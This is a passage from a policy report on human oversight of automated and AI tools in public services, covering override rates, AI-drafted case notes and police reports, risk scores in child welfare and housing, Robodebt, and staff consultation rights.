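| Staff can reverse the output | None, because clerks already could |
| Staff stay aware of automation bias | Little, because many already distrusted the tool |
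| Staff understand the system and its output | Some, if they learned how it awarded points |
| Staff have the necessary authority | Possibly large, if managers stopped treating overrides as a problem |
| Staff have the necessary support | Possibly large, if support included time to examine a case |

The duties that would have helped most are also the vaguest. The Act doesn't set a minimum time per case or prohibit an agency from demanding written reasons only for overrides. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that both laws fall short on the quality of oversight and on how human overseers fit into an organisation's governance. An agency could train its staff, give them a button for rejecting results, and claim to have complied, but still have an override rate of 1 percent.

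The Act is more specific about remote identification by face or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can exempt the police and border authorities from this requirement as disproportionate. A second check should catch some careless mistakes, but it would be less useful in a case like Robert Williams's in Detroit, where a second officer would have compared the same two pictures.

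Poland's tool would probably fall outside the Act, because people wrote its rules and set all its points, and the Act's definition of AI excludes systems that only carry out rules people have defined. But a clerk faces much the same pressure whether the points come from a ministry's spreadsheet or from machine learning, so the distinction has little to do with whether she needs protection. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, covers automated processing of any kind.

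Agencies also have more time to prepare, because the EU postponed the Act's high-risk duties shortly before they were due to begin in August 2026. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as benefit tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

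### When software only chooses whom to check

Rules about the final decision offer less protection when a tool is used earlier in the process. The UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a machine-learning model that helps choose which claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, its staff should review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews, Raising Concerns Over Transparency* reports that the department says a member of staff will always decide the outcome of a review. The department keeps some of the selection criteria confidential to protect the benefit system from fraud.

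In Poland the software's profile stood unless a clerk changed it, whereas the British model only proposes a review, so nobody's benefit is cut if the official does nothing. This protects claimants from the worst mistakes. But the official judges the case only after the department has selected the claimant for review. By the time an official finds nothing wrong and closes the review, the claimant may already have had to find documents and answer questions.

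The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, found that only 21 percent of reviews identify a payment error. *DWP's Targeted Case Review*, a guide from the Child Poverty Action Group, says DWP had expected about 30 percent. DWP says the programme has examined more than a million cases. If the 21 percent applied to all of them, nearly 800,000 reviews would have found no error. These figures describe the review programme as a whole, so they don't show how the new model performs. A better model could reduce needless reviews, which is a good reason to test one.

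The department already uses another model to flag requests for advances, which are loans to new claimants who are waiting for their first payment. It paid 1.4 million advances in the year to 2025, worth £0.8 billion, according to *Universal Credit Advances Model*, its fairness assessment of the tool. DWP told a parliamentary committee that staff rejected about 7,000 flagged requests over three years, which saved less than £5 million. Calculating how often staff disagreed with the model would also require the number of flagged requests they approved. The fairness assessment does cover how quickly claimants receive their money after a referral, which matters because someone who needs an advance may have nothing to live on while an official checks the request.

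Dedyaev argues that the character of a welfare algorithm depends mostly on who bears the consequences of its mistakes. In Michigan, a system called MiDAS falsely accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment benefit fraud. Officials switched it on with a single administrative decision, but reversing it took nine years and a $20 million settlement. The British arrangement puts more of the burden of a false alarm on the department, whose staff must review a request before they can reject it, though the claimant still suffers the delay.

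A human reviewer also can't correct mistakes in cases that never reach her. DWP told the committee in its letter that it had no formal programme of random checks to measure fraud in advances. It estimated this fraud at between nothing and £60 million for the year to 2025. If staff examined a random sample of requests that the model had not flagged, the department could estimate how much fraud the model misses. If the staff checking requests didn't know which ones the model had flagged, the department could also see whether flagged requests are more likely to be fraudulent than others.

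## How staff check text drafted by generative AI

Generative AI tools draft case notes, police reports and summaries of evidence for staff to check, rather than choosing cases for them to review. A draft contains dozens of statements instead of one recommendation, so staff usually override it by editing. A worker can see a wrong sentence on the screen, but to catch an omission she has to remember what is missing or go back to the source.

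### One visit, from recording to decision

Dozens of English councils are piloting tools that record a social care assessment, transcribe it and summarise it in a standard template, according to Meers, Leishman and Salter's *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (2026). *Kingston Council*, the Local Government Association's case study of one London borough, says the tools appeal because social workers take few notes during a visit, to keep the conversation personal, and then take longer to write the report.

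Suppose a social worker visits Mrs Ellis, who is 82, to find out what help she needs at home. The worker's phone records the conversation, and the tool drafts an assessment. (The case is invented.)

| What happened in the visit | AI draft | After the worker's check |
|---|---|---|
| Mrs Ellis said her late sister had kept falling | "Has a history of falls" | Corrected |
| She stopped halfway upstairs and gripped the rail, without speaking | Nothing | Added from memory |
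| She said she bathes "when Anna's here", which is twice a week | "Bathes with her daughter's help" | Unchanged |
| She mentioned forgetting her evening tablets | Nothing | Still missing |

The worker noticed the false statement because it surprised her. She remembered the stairs, which an audio recording could not capture. The line about bathing was true but left out how rarely it happened. Nothing in the draft reminded her of the tablets.

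She approves the text and it goes into the file. Two weeks later a colleague who has never met Mrs Ellis decides how much care the council will fund. The file mentions no problem with medication, so he arranges help in the mornings only. If the council has deleted the recording, nobody can find out what went wrong.

A worker relying on a few handwritten notes might also leave out details. In Joung, Nam and colleagues' *Making Visible, Making Invisible*, four South Korean social workers tried an AI note-taker for two weeks and reported that it picked up information they had missed in interviews. AI notes should therefore be compared with the notes staff would otherwise write. *One note in three* (2026) describes one such comparison from medicine in its review of earlier research. Thirty raters, who did not know which notes were written by AI, compared notes from eleven AI products with those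 of 18 people on five standard cases. The AI notes scored lower on every aspect of quality.

### What people change in a draft

Omissions seem to be the most common fault in AI-drafted medical notes. *One note in three* cites two tests. In one, of five products on 14 simulated consultations, omissions made up 76 percent of errors. In the other, of ChatGPT-4, they made up 86 percent. When doctors assessed 356 of their own AI-drafted notes, their most frequent concern was accidental omission, which they reported in 18 percent of notes, though they could report only the omissions they noticed.

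An omission can be easier to spot than an error. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts* (2026), beginners corrected AI-written video descriptions of the kind blind viewers use. Only one of 13 changed an instruction to turn a piece of paper 45 degrees, although the video showed a 90-degree turn. But most of those who edited the description of a cookery video restored an instruction that was conspicuously missing. How noticeable a fault is, and how easily the editor can check it, may matter more than its type. These editors could check the video, whereas a social worker checking a note the next morning may have only her memory.

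People also tend to accept or reject drafts whole. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), computer security analysts kept at least 95 percent of the AI draft in 59 of 108 reports. When they disliked a draft, they usually wrote their own from scratch instead of keeping the sound parts. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing* (2026), people who tested AI systems for faults submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports on their findings without editing them. One participant admitted to not spending much time thinking about the reports the AI had helped produce. Neither group was deciding anyone's care or liberty, so frontline staff may be more careful.

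Light editing, like a low override rate, can result from either automation bias or a good draft. The share of words changed is also a poor measure of an edit's importance, since the four words "forgets her evening tablets" would have changed Mrs Ellis's care.

### What British councils have measured

The main independent evidence on social work in Britain comes from a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society. The institute's Imogen Parker summarises the study in *Scribe and prejudice* (2026). Researchers interviewed 39 people in 17 English and Scottish councils between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), a social care advice organisation.

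Government Technology's *AI transcription in social work saving time* reports that almost all the social workers interviewed described meaningful benefits, and many believed they had saved time. Interviews can't establish how much time they saved or whether they spent it with clients. The councils' own evaluations focused on efficiency and paid less attention to the people receiving care. *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* (Eichler, 2026) adds that staff held widely different views on how accurate the tools were and who was responsible for oversight. Staff at a council that relies on social workers to check the text may therefore have quite different ideas of what checking involves.

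The study gives examples of harm but no error rate. The charity CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 85 local authorities use these tools in social care, and mentions official records containing false warnings that a person had suicidal thoughts. An attentive worker should catch such a serious mistake.

LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025) found that Gemma, a Google language model, played down women's physical and mental health problems compared with men's when it summarised case notes. A social worker checking a woman's summary has little chance of catching this bias, because each sentence may be defensible and she has no summary of a man with otherwise identical notes to compare it with. Only the council or the developer can look for the bias, by running many notes through the model with the person's sex changed.

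Councils could also test for omissions before they buy a tool. Ontario's auditor general reviewed how 20 approved medical note-takers handled two simulated consultations, and all 20 had some problem with accuracy, according to Ars Technica's *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026). A council could stage a visit that contains 30 known facts and count how many appear in the draft, then count again after a social worker has checked it. The second count is more useful, and a council can't get it from interviews.

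### Police reports and the time spent reviewing them

Better evidence on whether AI drafting saves time comes from policing. Draft One, made by the body-camera company Axon, transcribes a camera's audio, and a language model then writes the narrative of a police report from the transcript. *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) tested it in Manchester, New Hampshire, by randomly assigning 42 officers to use it and 43 to write reports as usual. Because the software works from audio, the officers' training encouraged them to say aloud what they saw and did.

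Researchers timed 755 reports in Manchester, from opening the template to submitting it, and found no significant difference between those written with Axon's software and those written without it. A comparison of 6,084 reports over a full year gave the same result. Axon's publicity had quoted an officer whose agency spent 82 percent less time on reports, a saving that would have cut Manchester's previous average from 55 minutes to about 10. The trial could have missed a saving of a few minutes, because the researchers planned it to detect a 10-minute difference and their calculation treated each officer's reports as unrelated.

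Ian Adams, who led the trial, said in RTI International's podcast *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026) that about half of the officers who used the tool nevertheless thought it had saved them time. He attributes this to wishful thinking. Some of them could have been right, since an average of no change might combine officers who gained time with others who lost it, but a police chief can't rely on officers' enthusiasm to measure whether the tool saves time.

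Departments' own figures are more favourable. In Fort Collins, Colorado, police said reports took an average of 8 minutes with Draft One and 23 without it, according to the broadcaster KQED. Officers in Campbell, California, estimated that they had saved 50 hours in the first month. Neither figure came from a randomised trial, so the officers may have used the software for easier reports. Anchorage police dropped Draft One after three months. According to the digital rights group EFF, their deputy chief told reporters that the time spent reviewing drafts had cut into the savings.

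Review takes a long time because an officer who doesn't know where the mistakes are has to check everything. Three doctors in *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) found AI drafts about as good as their own work and changed only about 8 percent of the content, but they didn't report a significant saving in time.

The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation that opposes these tools, describes a later study of report quality. In the study, 92 senior officers rated 80 reports, 20 of them drafted with Draft One. The officers could not tell which reports were AI-assisted. They rated those reports no better overall and significantly less accurate (p = 0.038), a difference that would move a typical report from the 50th percentile to the 36th. The officers had not been at the incidents, so they could judge only how accurate the reports seemed. Accuracy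 was also one of five qualities they rated, so a single result at that significance level could be due to chance.

Adams also worries that officers remember less of an event when they review a report than when they write one, and a defence lawyer may question them about it in court a year later. General research on memory supports him, but the Manchester trial measured only time. He recommends that officers begin with their own notes or dictation, let the software put these into good English, and then edit every sentence. England's inspectors of children's homes already work in roughly this order. Ofsted's *AI Writing Assistant (Social Care)*, an official record, describes a tool that suggests wording for three sections of a report from the written evidence inspectors have collected.

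### Two withdrawn rulings

Checks on AI-drafted text have failed conspicuously in American courts, but there is little data on how well they work in general. In July 2025 Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew an opinion in a securities case after a lawyer pointed out invented quotations and misreported outcomes of earlier cases. The same month Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, replaced an order that named parties who were not in the lawsuit. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published in October 2025, Neals said that an intern had used ChatGPT, and Wingate said that a law clerk had used Perplexity, another AI tool. Both said the drafts had gone out before the usual review.

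These cases show that a judge can sign a ruling without anyone having checked its citations, but they don't establish how often AI-drafted rulings contain errors or whether judges save any time. Under Wingate's fairly laborious remedy, a second clerk now reviews each draft, and staff attach printed copies of the cases it cites.

The errors came to light partly because the losing side in a court case has good reason to look up the quotations in a ruling, and the earlier cases they come from are public. Mrs Ellis may never read her assessment, and her daughter has no transcript to compare with it. A social worker's check therefore matters more than a judge's in one respect, because nobody else is likely to repeat it.

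### Keeping the first draft and signing the last one

An agency can keep the AI's first draft and require the worker to vouch for the final text. California requires its police agencies to do both. It was the first American state to make officers disclose that AI helped write a report, according to Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*. Under California's *Penal Code section 13663*, as it stood in August 2026, each police agency must have a policy requiring these reports to name the AI program and state that AI wrote them fully or in part. The officer must sign to verify that he has reviewed the contents and that the facts are "true and correct".

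The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report. It must also keep a record of who used the software and which footage went into it. A draft does not count as the officer's statement, so correcting one shouldn't by itself suggest that the officer has changed his story.

With the first draft, a defence lawyer can see whether the phrase "reached for his waistband" came from the software or the officer, and a supervisor can find officers who never change a word. But comparing the draft with the final report won't reveal a fact that is missing from both, so somebody has to watch the footage. The section requires the agency to record which footage it used, but does not itself set how long the footage must be kept. The California Legislature considered a version of the bill that covered every draft before the final report. Under the narrower rule, which covers only the first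 draft, the agency may discard a second draft produced by the software, and a reader could then mistake the software's later wording for the officer's.

An officer can honestly sign a declaration that every fact in an AI-drafted report is correct, even if the report leaves out that the suspect asked for a doctor. A better declaration would add that the officer knows of nothing important that is missing. Even then, a signature mainly establishes who is responsible, and an officer in a hurry can sign without reading. Axon says that Draft One, its report-drafting software, can insert deliberate errors for officers to find. This tests whether the officer read those sentences, but not whether he noticed what the software left out.

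California's courts chose lighter requirements. Rule 10.430, which the state's Judicial Council adopted in July 2025, requires courts that allow generative AI to adopt a policy on its use. Staff must take reasonable steps to verify AI-generated material and correct errors. The rule requires disclosure only when a work provided to the public consists entirely of AI output, so a clerk who rewrites one paragraph of an AI draft does not have to disclose that AI wrote the rest. The rule does not require courts to keep drafts. It also excludes judges' work in deciding cases, for which the council adopted a separate, advisory standard.

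### Reading a summary before the evidence

Staff can also receive AI-generated text at the start of a case. The UK's Disclosure and Barring Service decides who may not work with children or vulnerable adults, and its guidance lets employers attach up to 35 files when they refer someone. An AI tool now summarises the evidence, citing the original documents, and caseworkers see the summary when they first open the case. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes at length from the service's official transparency record.

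About 16 caseworkers will use the tool on some 1,200 cases a month. They must still review the evidence, and they make every decision. Before launch, the service tested the tool on fabricated data, then on 15 redacted training cases of up to 60 pages each, and finally on about 140 real cases. Illingworth found no published figure for how often the summaries are right.

The record lists inaccuracies, omissions and undue reliance among the risks. Its safeguards against undue reliance are training, guidance, management oversight, quality checks and a requirement that staff read the sources. Automated checks also test whether the summary follows from the passages the software retrieved. Illingworth points out that a summary can pass these checks even if the software never retrieved the most important page.

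He goes too far in suggesting that the service has decided the files aren't worth a person's time, because its rules require staff to read them. Staff may also have time to do so, since each caseworker has about 75 cases a month, or nearly four a day, which leaves around two hours for each. His worry about omissions is better founded. People the service intends to bar see the evidence and have eight weeks to respond, so they can point out mistakes. But if a caseworker closes a referral because the summary left out an earlier complaint, nobody receives a letter, and the error may go unnoticed unless the person harms someone.

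Douglas County's caseworkers had to discuss a report before they opened the risk score. The service could likewise withhold the summary until the caseworker has read the file and written down her first view. The summary might then remind her of a page she had skimmed, although she would save less time.

*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what an accuracy test might find. Working with a Canadian child welfare agency, the team gave a language model 6,031 past case notes from 100 families. The model summarised each note, then used its summary to judge whether the note showed work on a goal in the family's plan. A researcher labelled the same notes by hand and consulted agency staff about doubtful ones.

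| Length of case | Model agreed with the researcher | Relevant notes the model missed | Irrelevant notes it marked relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–145 days | 80.4% | 13.5% | 26.5% |
| 146–232 days | 78.2% | 13.5% | 32.4% |
| 233–387 days | 72.7% | 14.6% | 47.0% |
| 388–840 days | 73.0% | 13.4% | 38.2% |

The model missed one note because it didn't connect a hospital's initials and the phrase "Form 1" with mental health care, a link any local caseworker would make. Other disagreements had no clear answer. One family planned to work with a mediator, but because of the parents' conflict, the caseworker reluctantly did the mediating herself. Even the agency's staff saw arguments for and against counting this as progress.

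The agency did not use the model in live cases. The researchers chose a small model from 2024 because it could run on their own computers, and they removed the names that would have shown who did what. A newer model with the full notes would probably make fewer mistakes. The gap between short and long cases may be harder to close, because long cases departed from their written plans as new problems arose. An overall accuracy figure for the barring service's summaries could hide a similar gap, so the service would do better to report accuracy separately for short referrals and for those with dozens of files.

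## How staff knowledge and interests can enter design and adoption

By the time a caseworker sees a score or an AI summary, other people have decided what the tool produces, which records it uses and what she must do if she disagrees. Frontline staff can often see problems in these choices that designers miss. An agency that asks for their views will hear about these problems and also about staff's own interests in how the tool works.

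### What staff know and what they want

Staff know the context of a case, such as whether five reports about a family came from five worried neighbours or one angry former partner. They know how records are made, including which boxes colleagues fill in by guesswork. They know what an intervention can achieve, for example that a referral to a residential centre with no free places won't help. They have also seen cases too rare for a statistical model to learn from. Staff have good reasons to work around a tool that ignores this knowledge, as caseworkers did with the assessment that set foster parents' pay.

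Their interests can count for or against the same tool, depending on how the agency introduces it.

| Interest | A reason to accept a tool | A reason to resist it |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | It supports a decision the worker wants to make | It makes disagreement difficult |
| Manageable work | It saves typing or searching | It adds forms or brings in more cases |
| Protection from blame | She can point to its recommendation | A record shows that she overrode a warning |
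| Secure jobs | It takes over only the dull tasks | It does the part that needed her training |
| Limits on monitoring | Managers can't use its records to judge her | Managers can track every decision |

A complaint can express both knowledge and an interest. A worker who objects that a tool misjudges her cases may be right about the cases and also worried about her job. Her worry doesn't make her wrong, and the agency can check what she says about the cases against its files. Her wish for job security is neither true nor false, so the agency has to negotiate over it.

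In *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making*, Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller (2021) describe a workshop they held, where 35 to 40 Danish caseworkers shared their knowledge and expressed their interests. Nine or ten of the caseworkers had worked in job centres. The group discussed an invented 40-year-old jobseeker with arthritis and early signs of depression, then voted on what an algorithm should do at four points in the case.

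| Decision | Algorithm may decide | Algorithm may advise | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to request medical records | 9 | 14 | 0 |
| Whether to begin with a gentle internship | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| Whether the internship is going well | 0 | 19 | 2 |
| Whether to move to a less demanding one | 1 | 13 | 7 |

In later interviews, job centre caseworkers explained why requesting medical records, which had looked like the easiest decision to automate, was harder than it seemed. One had recently met a client in a psychiatric hospital, and in such cases doctors may still be working out the diagnosis. Clients can also take a request for their records as a sign of distrust, so a caseworker may wait until they know each other better. The voters had oversimplified their own profession's work when they considered it in the abstract, and an agency that consults staff with a questionnaire could get similarly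 oversimplified answers.

Many of the caseworkers wanted AI to support their arguments. It could help them persuade a manager to pay for a medical report, or a client to accept an internship because it had helped most people in the same position. One would have liked an alert that a client had failed to complete nine internships, but added that "it should not be archived". Keeping no record would protect his discretion, but it would also prevent anyone from checking whether the alert had influenced him. Others feared that they would lose their skills, as people who rely on satellite navigation forget how to find their way, or that they would no longer need to ask colleagues for advice.

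### How hotline workers in Allegheny County studied their own tool

The child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a risk score since 2016. Like Douglas County's score, it ranges from 1 to 20 and predicts removal from home within two years. A call screener takes the report, runs the score and recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. The supervisor has to go through an override procedure to close a report that scores 18 or above.

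For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022), researchers spent about 37.5 hours in the office over two visits, observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. They watched screeners take 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation using the score, and watched two supervisors make 14 decisions. Staff explained their thinking aloud as they worked and each gave an interview afterwards, so the researchers could compare what people did with what they believed they did. One screener said the score had never changed her recommendation, but the researchers saw her switch from closing a report to investigating it because the score was high.

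The county had published detailed documents about the model for outsiders, but told its own staff little, to stop them manipulating the inputs. Staff investigated the model themselves. They bet on what a score would be before running it, and discussed surprising scores across the open office. Some ran the score without one family member, then again with that person included, to see how much the score changed.

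Their conclusions were mostly right about which facts mattered, but less reliable on the details.

| Staff believed the score rose with | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Repeated reports about a family | Past reports raised the score |
| Younger children | Infants and preschool children counted for more than teenagers |
| More people in the report | More parents, victims and alleged perpetrators raised it, but more children lowered it |
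| More contact with public services | Some health and juvenile probation records raised it, but it had ignored welfare benefit records since 2018 |

Staff used these beliefs to decide when to distrust a score. When separated parents kept reporting each other, for instance, staff discounted the effect of the repeated reports. One screener thought a score was high because it took into account a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. This helps to explain the earlier finding that Allegheny's staff were less likely to follow scores that a technical fault had made wrong. But a mistaken belief could also lead them to discount a sound score.

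Secrecy didn't fully prevent manipulation either. One worker who believed that the type of allegation affected the score avoided entering too many types when doing so might raise the score unfairly. Secrecy also didn't build trust. A supervisor ran one score repeatedly and saw it fall from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the inputs, and a screener compared using the tool to religious faith.

### A two-year prediction for a decision about today

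More training would be least likely to settle the disagreement about the model's target. Staff saw their job as deciding whether a child was in danger now, while the score predicted whether the child would be removed from home within two years. A teenager who had missed school might get a high score because of his family's long history with public services, even though nobody had reported anything dangerous. One screener also noticed that the prediction was circular, since only the agency can remove a child and so its involvement makes removal more likely.

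The designers had chosen the long period because they expected staff to concentrate on immediate danger and wanted the score to cover what staff would overlook. That is a reasonable aim, since neglect can do serious harm without any single alarming incident. Whether a hotline should consider long-term risk at all depends on what screening is for, which can't be settled by the model's accuracy or the staff's experience. But even the workers who accepted the aim didn't know how to combine a two-year risk with the current allegation, and the county had not explained how.

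Another reason several workers followed high scores against their own judgement was that they sensed an unstated limit on overriding the mandatory investigations. Analysts met every month to discuss how often staff did this, and supervisors had to justify each override in writing. Some staff had stopped sending comments about scores they doubted, because the replies only explained why the score was right.

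The changes they wanted were fairly modest:

- a list of the main factors behind each score, and of the people in the report who had contributed to it
- a way to see how the score would change without a particular fact
- a way to add context, such as a dispute between the parents
- an explanation of middling scores, which they generally ignored
- help in justifying a decision to the caseworkers who would investigate, who couldn't see the score
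- useful answers to their comments

The county had already made one such change in 2018, when it added broad types of allegation to the model because staff wanted the current report to affect the score. When the researchers visited, some staff still believed that the allegation had little or no effect. Agencies therefore also need to tell staff when they act on a suggestion.

Kawakami and colleagues studied 13 people in one office and didn't test whether any of these changes would improve decisions. A list of main factors might help staff notice one that is irrelevant, or simply give them better arguments for views they already held.

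### Two groups assess a housing score

The people a tool ranks have knowledge too, and it doesn't always match what staff know. Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*, asked both groups about a tool that ranks homeless people for housing in an American county. The county could house fewer than half of those who needed it. The tool used official records to predict whether, over the next 12 months, a person would visit an emergency room more than four times, have a publicly funded stay in a mental health hospital, or be booked into jail. It combined the three predictions into a score from 1 to 10, and higher scores gave access to more support.

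The researchers interviewed four county workers, five people from charities that serve the homeless, and 12 people who were or had been homeless. To explain how the system was designed, they drew comic strips about eight stages of the process, from defining the problem to collecting feedback. Each strip began a story and left a panel blank. The participant suggested what should happen next, heard some anonymous answers from the other groups, and then saw what the county had done. Sessions lasted 108 minutes on average and were one-to-one, so a homeless person didn't have to criticise the system in front of the staff who ran it.

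Participants without technical training found specific faults in the model. County workers knew that people sometimes go to an emergency room to escape the cold, and that someone who stops going may have moved into a tent and become more ill. The model would then count worsening health as an improvement. Homeless people explained why someone might avoid services altogether. One had left a hospital in pain after staff searched him three times. Another said doctors had missed her cancer because they assumed she wanted opioids. Charity staff added that free clinics often keep no records, and that a young woman newly on the street might score close to zero even though she was in great danger.

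Some people objected to the outcomes the tool was built to predict. All three cost public agencies money, and one charity worker suspected that the tool measured cost to institutions better than harm to people. The score may still be useful, since someone who is often in hospital or jail may be in real trouble, but "vulnerability" was too generous a name for what the tool predicted.

Participants also disagreed with one another. A charity worker thought a fair ranking had to take account of race, while a homeless man who described himself as African American did not think race should matter. County workers valued an alternative questionnaire they could use when a score seemed wrong, although managers discouraged its use. A homeless participant said he had got housing through the questionnaire because he was good at tests. Some participants opposed ranking people for housing at all.

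Before adopting the new tool, the county discussed its old questionnaire with staff and charities at least once a year. It held some meetings about the algorithm before launch, but participants recalled no follow-up. One county worker doubted that people outside the technical team could say anything useful about the model, as opposed to the housing programmes. Kuo and colleagues' sessions suggest that they can, but the researchers found their homeless participants through county workers and charities, so they probably heard less from people who avoid services entirely, who are also missing from the records.

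### What staff noticed about Robodebt

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff noticed a serious fault and management did not act. From 2016 the Department of Human Services used software to compare benefit recipients' reported earnings with their annual income in tax records. Benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight, but if a recipient didn't supply payslips or other details, the software often spread the annual figure evenly across the fortnights and treated any difference as a debt.

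Suppose a man has no earnings for 13 fortnights and correctly claims benefits. He then stops claiming and earns 2,000 Australian dollars in each of the next 13 fortnights, for an annual income of 26,000 dollars. If his employer's record covers the whole year, averaging gives 1,000 dollars in every fortnight. The software then counts 13,000 dollars as undeclared earnings from his time on benefits, although every figure he reported was true.

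Compliance officers had previously examined such mismatches themselves and could ask employers for payslips. They knew that many recipients had irregular work, so an average was a poor guide to their income in a particular fortnight. They also saw simpler errors, such as the software counting a job twice because the employer's name appeared in two forms. In January 2017 one officer told *The Guardian* anonymously that staff had been told not to correct mistakes they noticed unless the recipient raised them. Colleen Taylor, another compliance officer, wrote about her concerns to the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell, early that year. The staff's union also took members' warnings to a Senate inquiry.

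The department kept averaging incomes until November 2019, when it faced a court challenge it could not win. The government later agreed to refund about 470,000 debts. In 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported that the scheme had been unlawful, and that Campbell "did nothing of substance" when she received information that exposed this. Staff told the commission they felt managers had disregarded them. It recommended that the agency consult frontline staff on new programmes and set up proper channels for their feedback.

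More consultation might not have stopped Robodebt. Government lawyers had already advised in 2014 that this kind of income averaging was inconsistent with the law, and ministers expected large savings. The department had the information it needed from several sources, but no one outside the chain of command could make it stop and answer the warnings. An independent reviewer with the power to suspend the scheme might have done so.

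### Bringing in a tool step by step

An agency can use staff knowledge at each stage of introducing a tool, but the evidence covers individual steps rather than the whole process. *Co-Producing AI* (2025) cites studies from fields such as logistics and clinical care which suggest that involving frontline users can improve performance and reveal risks that developers miss. These studies support involving staff in general, but do not establish when or how an agency should do so.

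1. Choose the decision and the target. Staff should describe the decision they actually make, then say what they would do differently if the prediction were high. If they have no answer, the agency has probably chosen the wrong target or hasn't decided what the tool is for. The interviews in Allegheny and the housing study show that staff can spot a mismatch. They don't show that a target chosen with staff leads to better decisions, so this step is reasoned advice.

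2. Map how data enter the system. For each input, the agency should find out who records it, when, from what source, and what that person gains or loses from the answer. There is good evidence of the problem, such as the two Virginia officers who counted different hours as a job. There is little evidence on whether mapping the inputs in advance solves it.

3. Test the tool on past cases with staff. An agency could take 200 closed reports, hide what happened later, and ask workers to record a decision before they see the score. If they and the tool disagree on 40, they can discuss those first, followed by a sample of the other 160 in case both made the same mistake. The Danish votes are a reason to use real files instead of short scenarios. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded in 2017 that more rigorous testing with recipients and staff, and a more gradual launch, could have reduced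 many of Robodebt's problems. That is a judgement made afterwards, and it didn't address whether the scheme was lawful.

4. Run a trial with a comparison group. This step has the strongest evidence behind it, because trials have corrected confident impressions. The Manchester trial, for instance, contradicted police officers who thought AI drafting had saved them time. Staff should help decide beforehand how they will use the output, so that the trial doesn't end up testing different programmes, as Shreveport's did.

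5. Record reasons for overrides. Written reasons can reveal a missing fact, but in Poland and Allegheny the extra work gave staff a reason to agree with the tool. An agency could instead ask for a reason in one case in ten, chosen at random before the worker sees the output, whether or not she then follows it. Agreeing would no longer save her any writing. With an override rate of 4 percent, though, 1,000 cases would produce only about four reasons for overrides, so she should also be able to add a comment in any other case. Nobody appears to have tested this arrangement in a public agency.

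6. Review what happened after overrides. The agency should group them by reason, for instance all reports closed because the parents were in a dispute, and compare the results with those of similar cases. Some bail judges overrode successfully but were hard to identify, so reviews are better for learning which reasons are sound than for ranking workers. The selective labels problem also remains. Investigating a random sample of closed reports would reveal more, but it would put families through an investigation mainly to collect data. Hospital records are a less intrusive source, though they miss most neglect.

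7. Revise the tool or withdraw it. An agency should set the conditions for withdrawal before launch, when it has less to defend. This too is mainly reasoned advice, supported by a few cases. Illinois dropped a private tool called Rapid Safety Feedback in 2017, after it had given more than 4,000 children at least a 90 percent chance of death or serious injury. The alerts overwhelmed caseworkers, and the agency's director said that the tool was not predicting the worst cases. Kawakami and colleagues cite Illinois as an example of tools that failed because of concerns among staff or affected communities. Here the staff's complaint about workload was also a sign that the predictions were wrong.

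Mushkani (2026), in *Voices in the Loop*, catalogued 131 projects worldwide that describe themselves as participatory and found that people took part mostly in defining the problem, evaluating the system or governing it, and less often in developing or training the model. Many of the faults staff found in the housing tool, such as counting emergency room visits, come from choices made during development. The catalogue relies on what projects report about themselves in public documents, mostly found through searches in English and German.

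### Unions and rights to consultation

Employers can ignore staff who criticise a tool individually, or label them difficult, but a union can insist on an answer. Participatory design, which involves users in designing technology, began partly for this reason. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, trace it to Scandinavian projects in which trade unions backed workers' demands. One of these projects, UTOPIA, resulted in a legal agreement. Pandey and Saxena argue that American designers later kept the workshops but lost the independent power that had made employers listen.

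Some workers have a formal right to be consulted. Services Australia, the renamed department that ran Robodebt, has a workplace agreement covering 2025 and 2026 that requires it to consult staff on major changes, including new technology, if these are likely to affect employees significantly. Such effects include lost jobs, different hours and retraining. The agreement might therefore not require consultation on a tool that sent false debts to the public but left every job intact.

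Recent American proposals also mostly protect workers' own conditions. In 2025 Washington State's lower house passed a bill requiring public employers to bargain over AI that affects wages or performance evaluations, but it did not become law that year. The White House budget office told federal agencies in an April 2025 memorandum to seek feedback from end users and the public on high-impact AI "where appropriate", and gave them a year to introduce this and other safeguards. The memorandum covers what staff know as well as how a tool affects them, although "where appropriate" leaves agencies a lot of discretion. In March 2025 President Trump ordered an end to collective bargaining at many federal agencies, so their staff may be able to comment on a tool but not negotiate over it.

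The EU's AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before the workers are subject to a high-risk system at work. This duty doesn't require employers to seek agreement. A tool that scores benefit claimants changes the caseworker's job, but the duty may not apply because the claimants are the ones subject to the tool.

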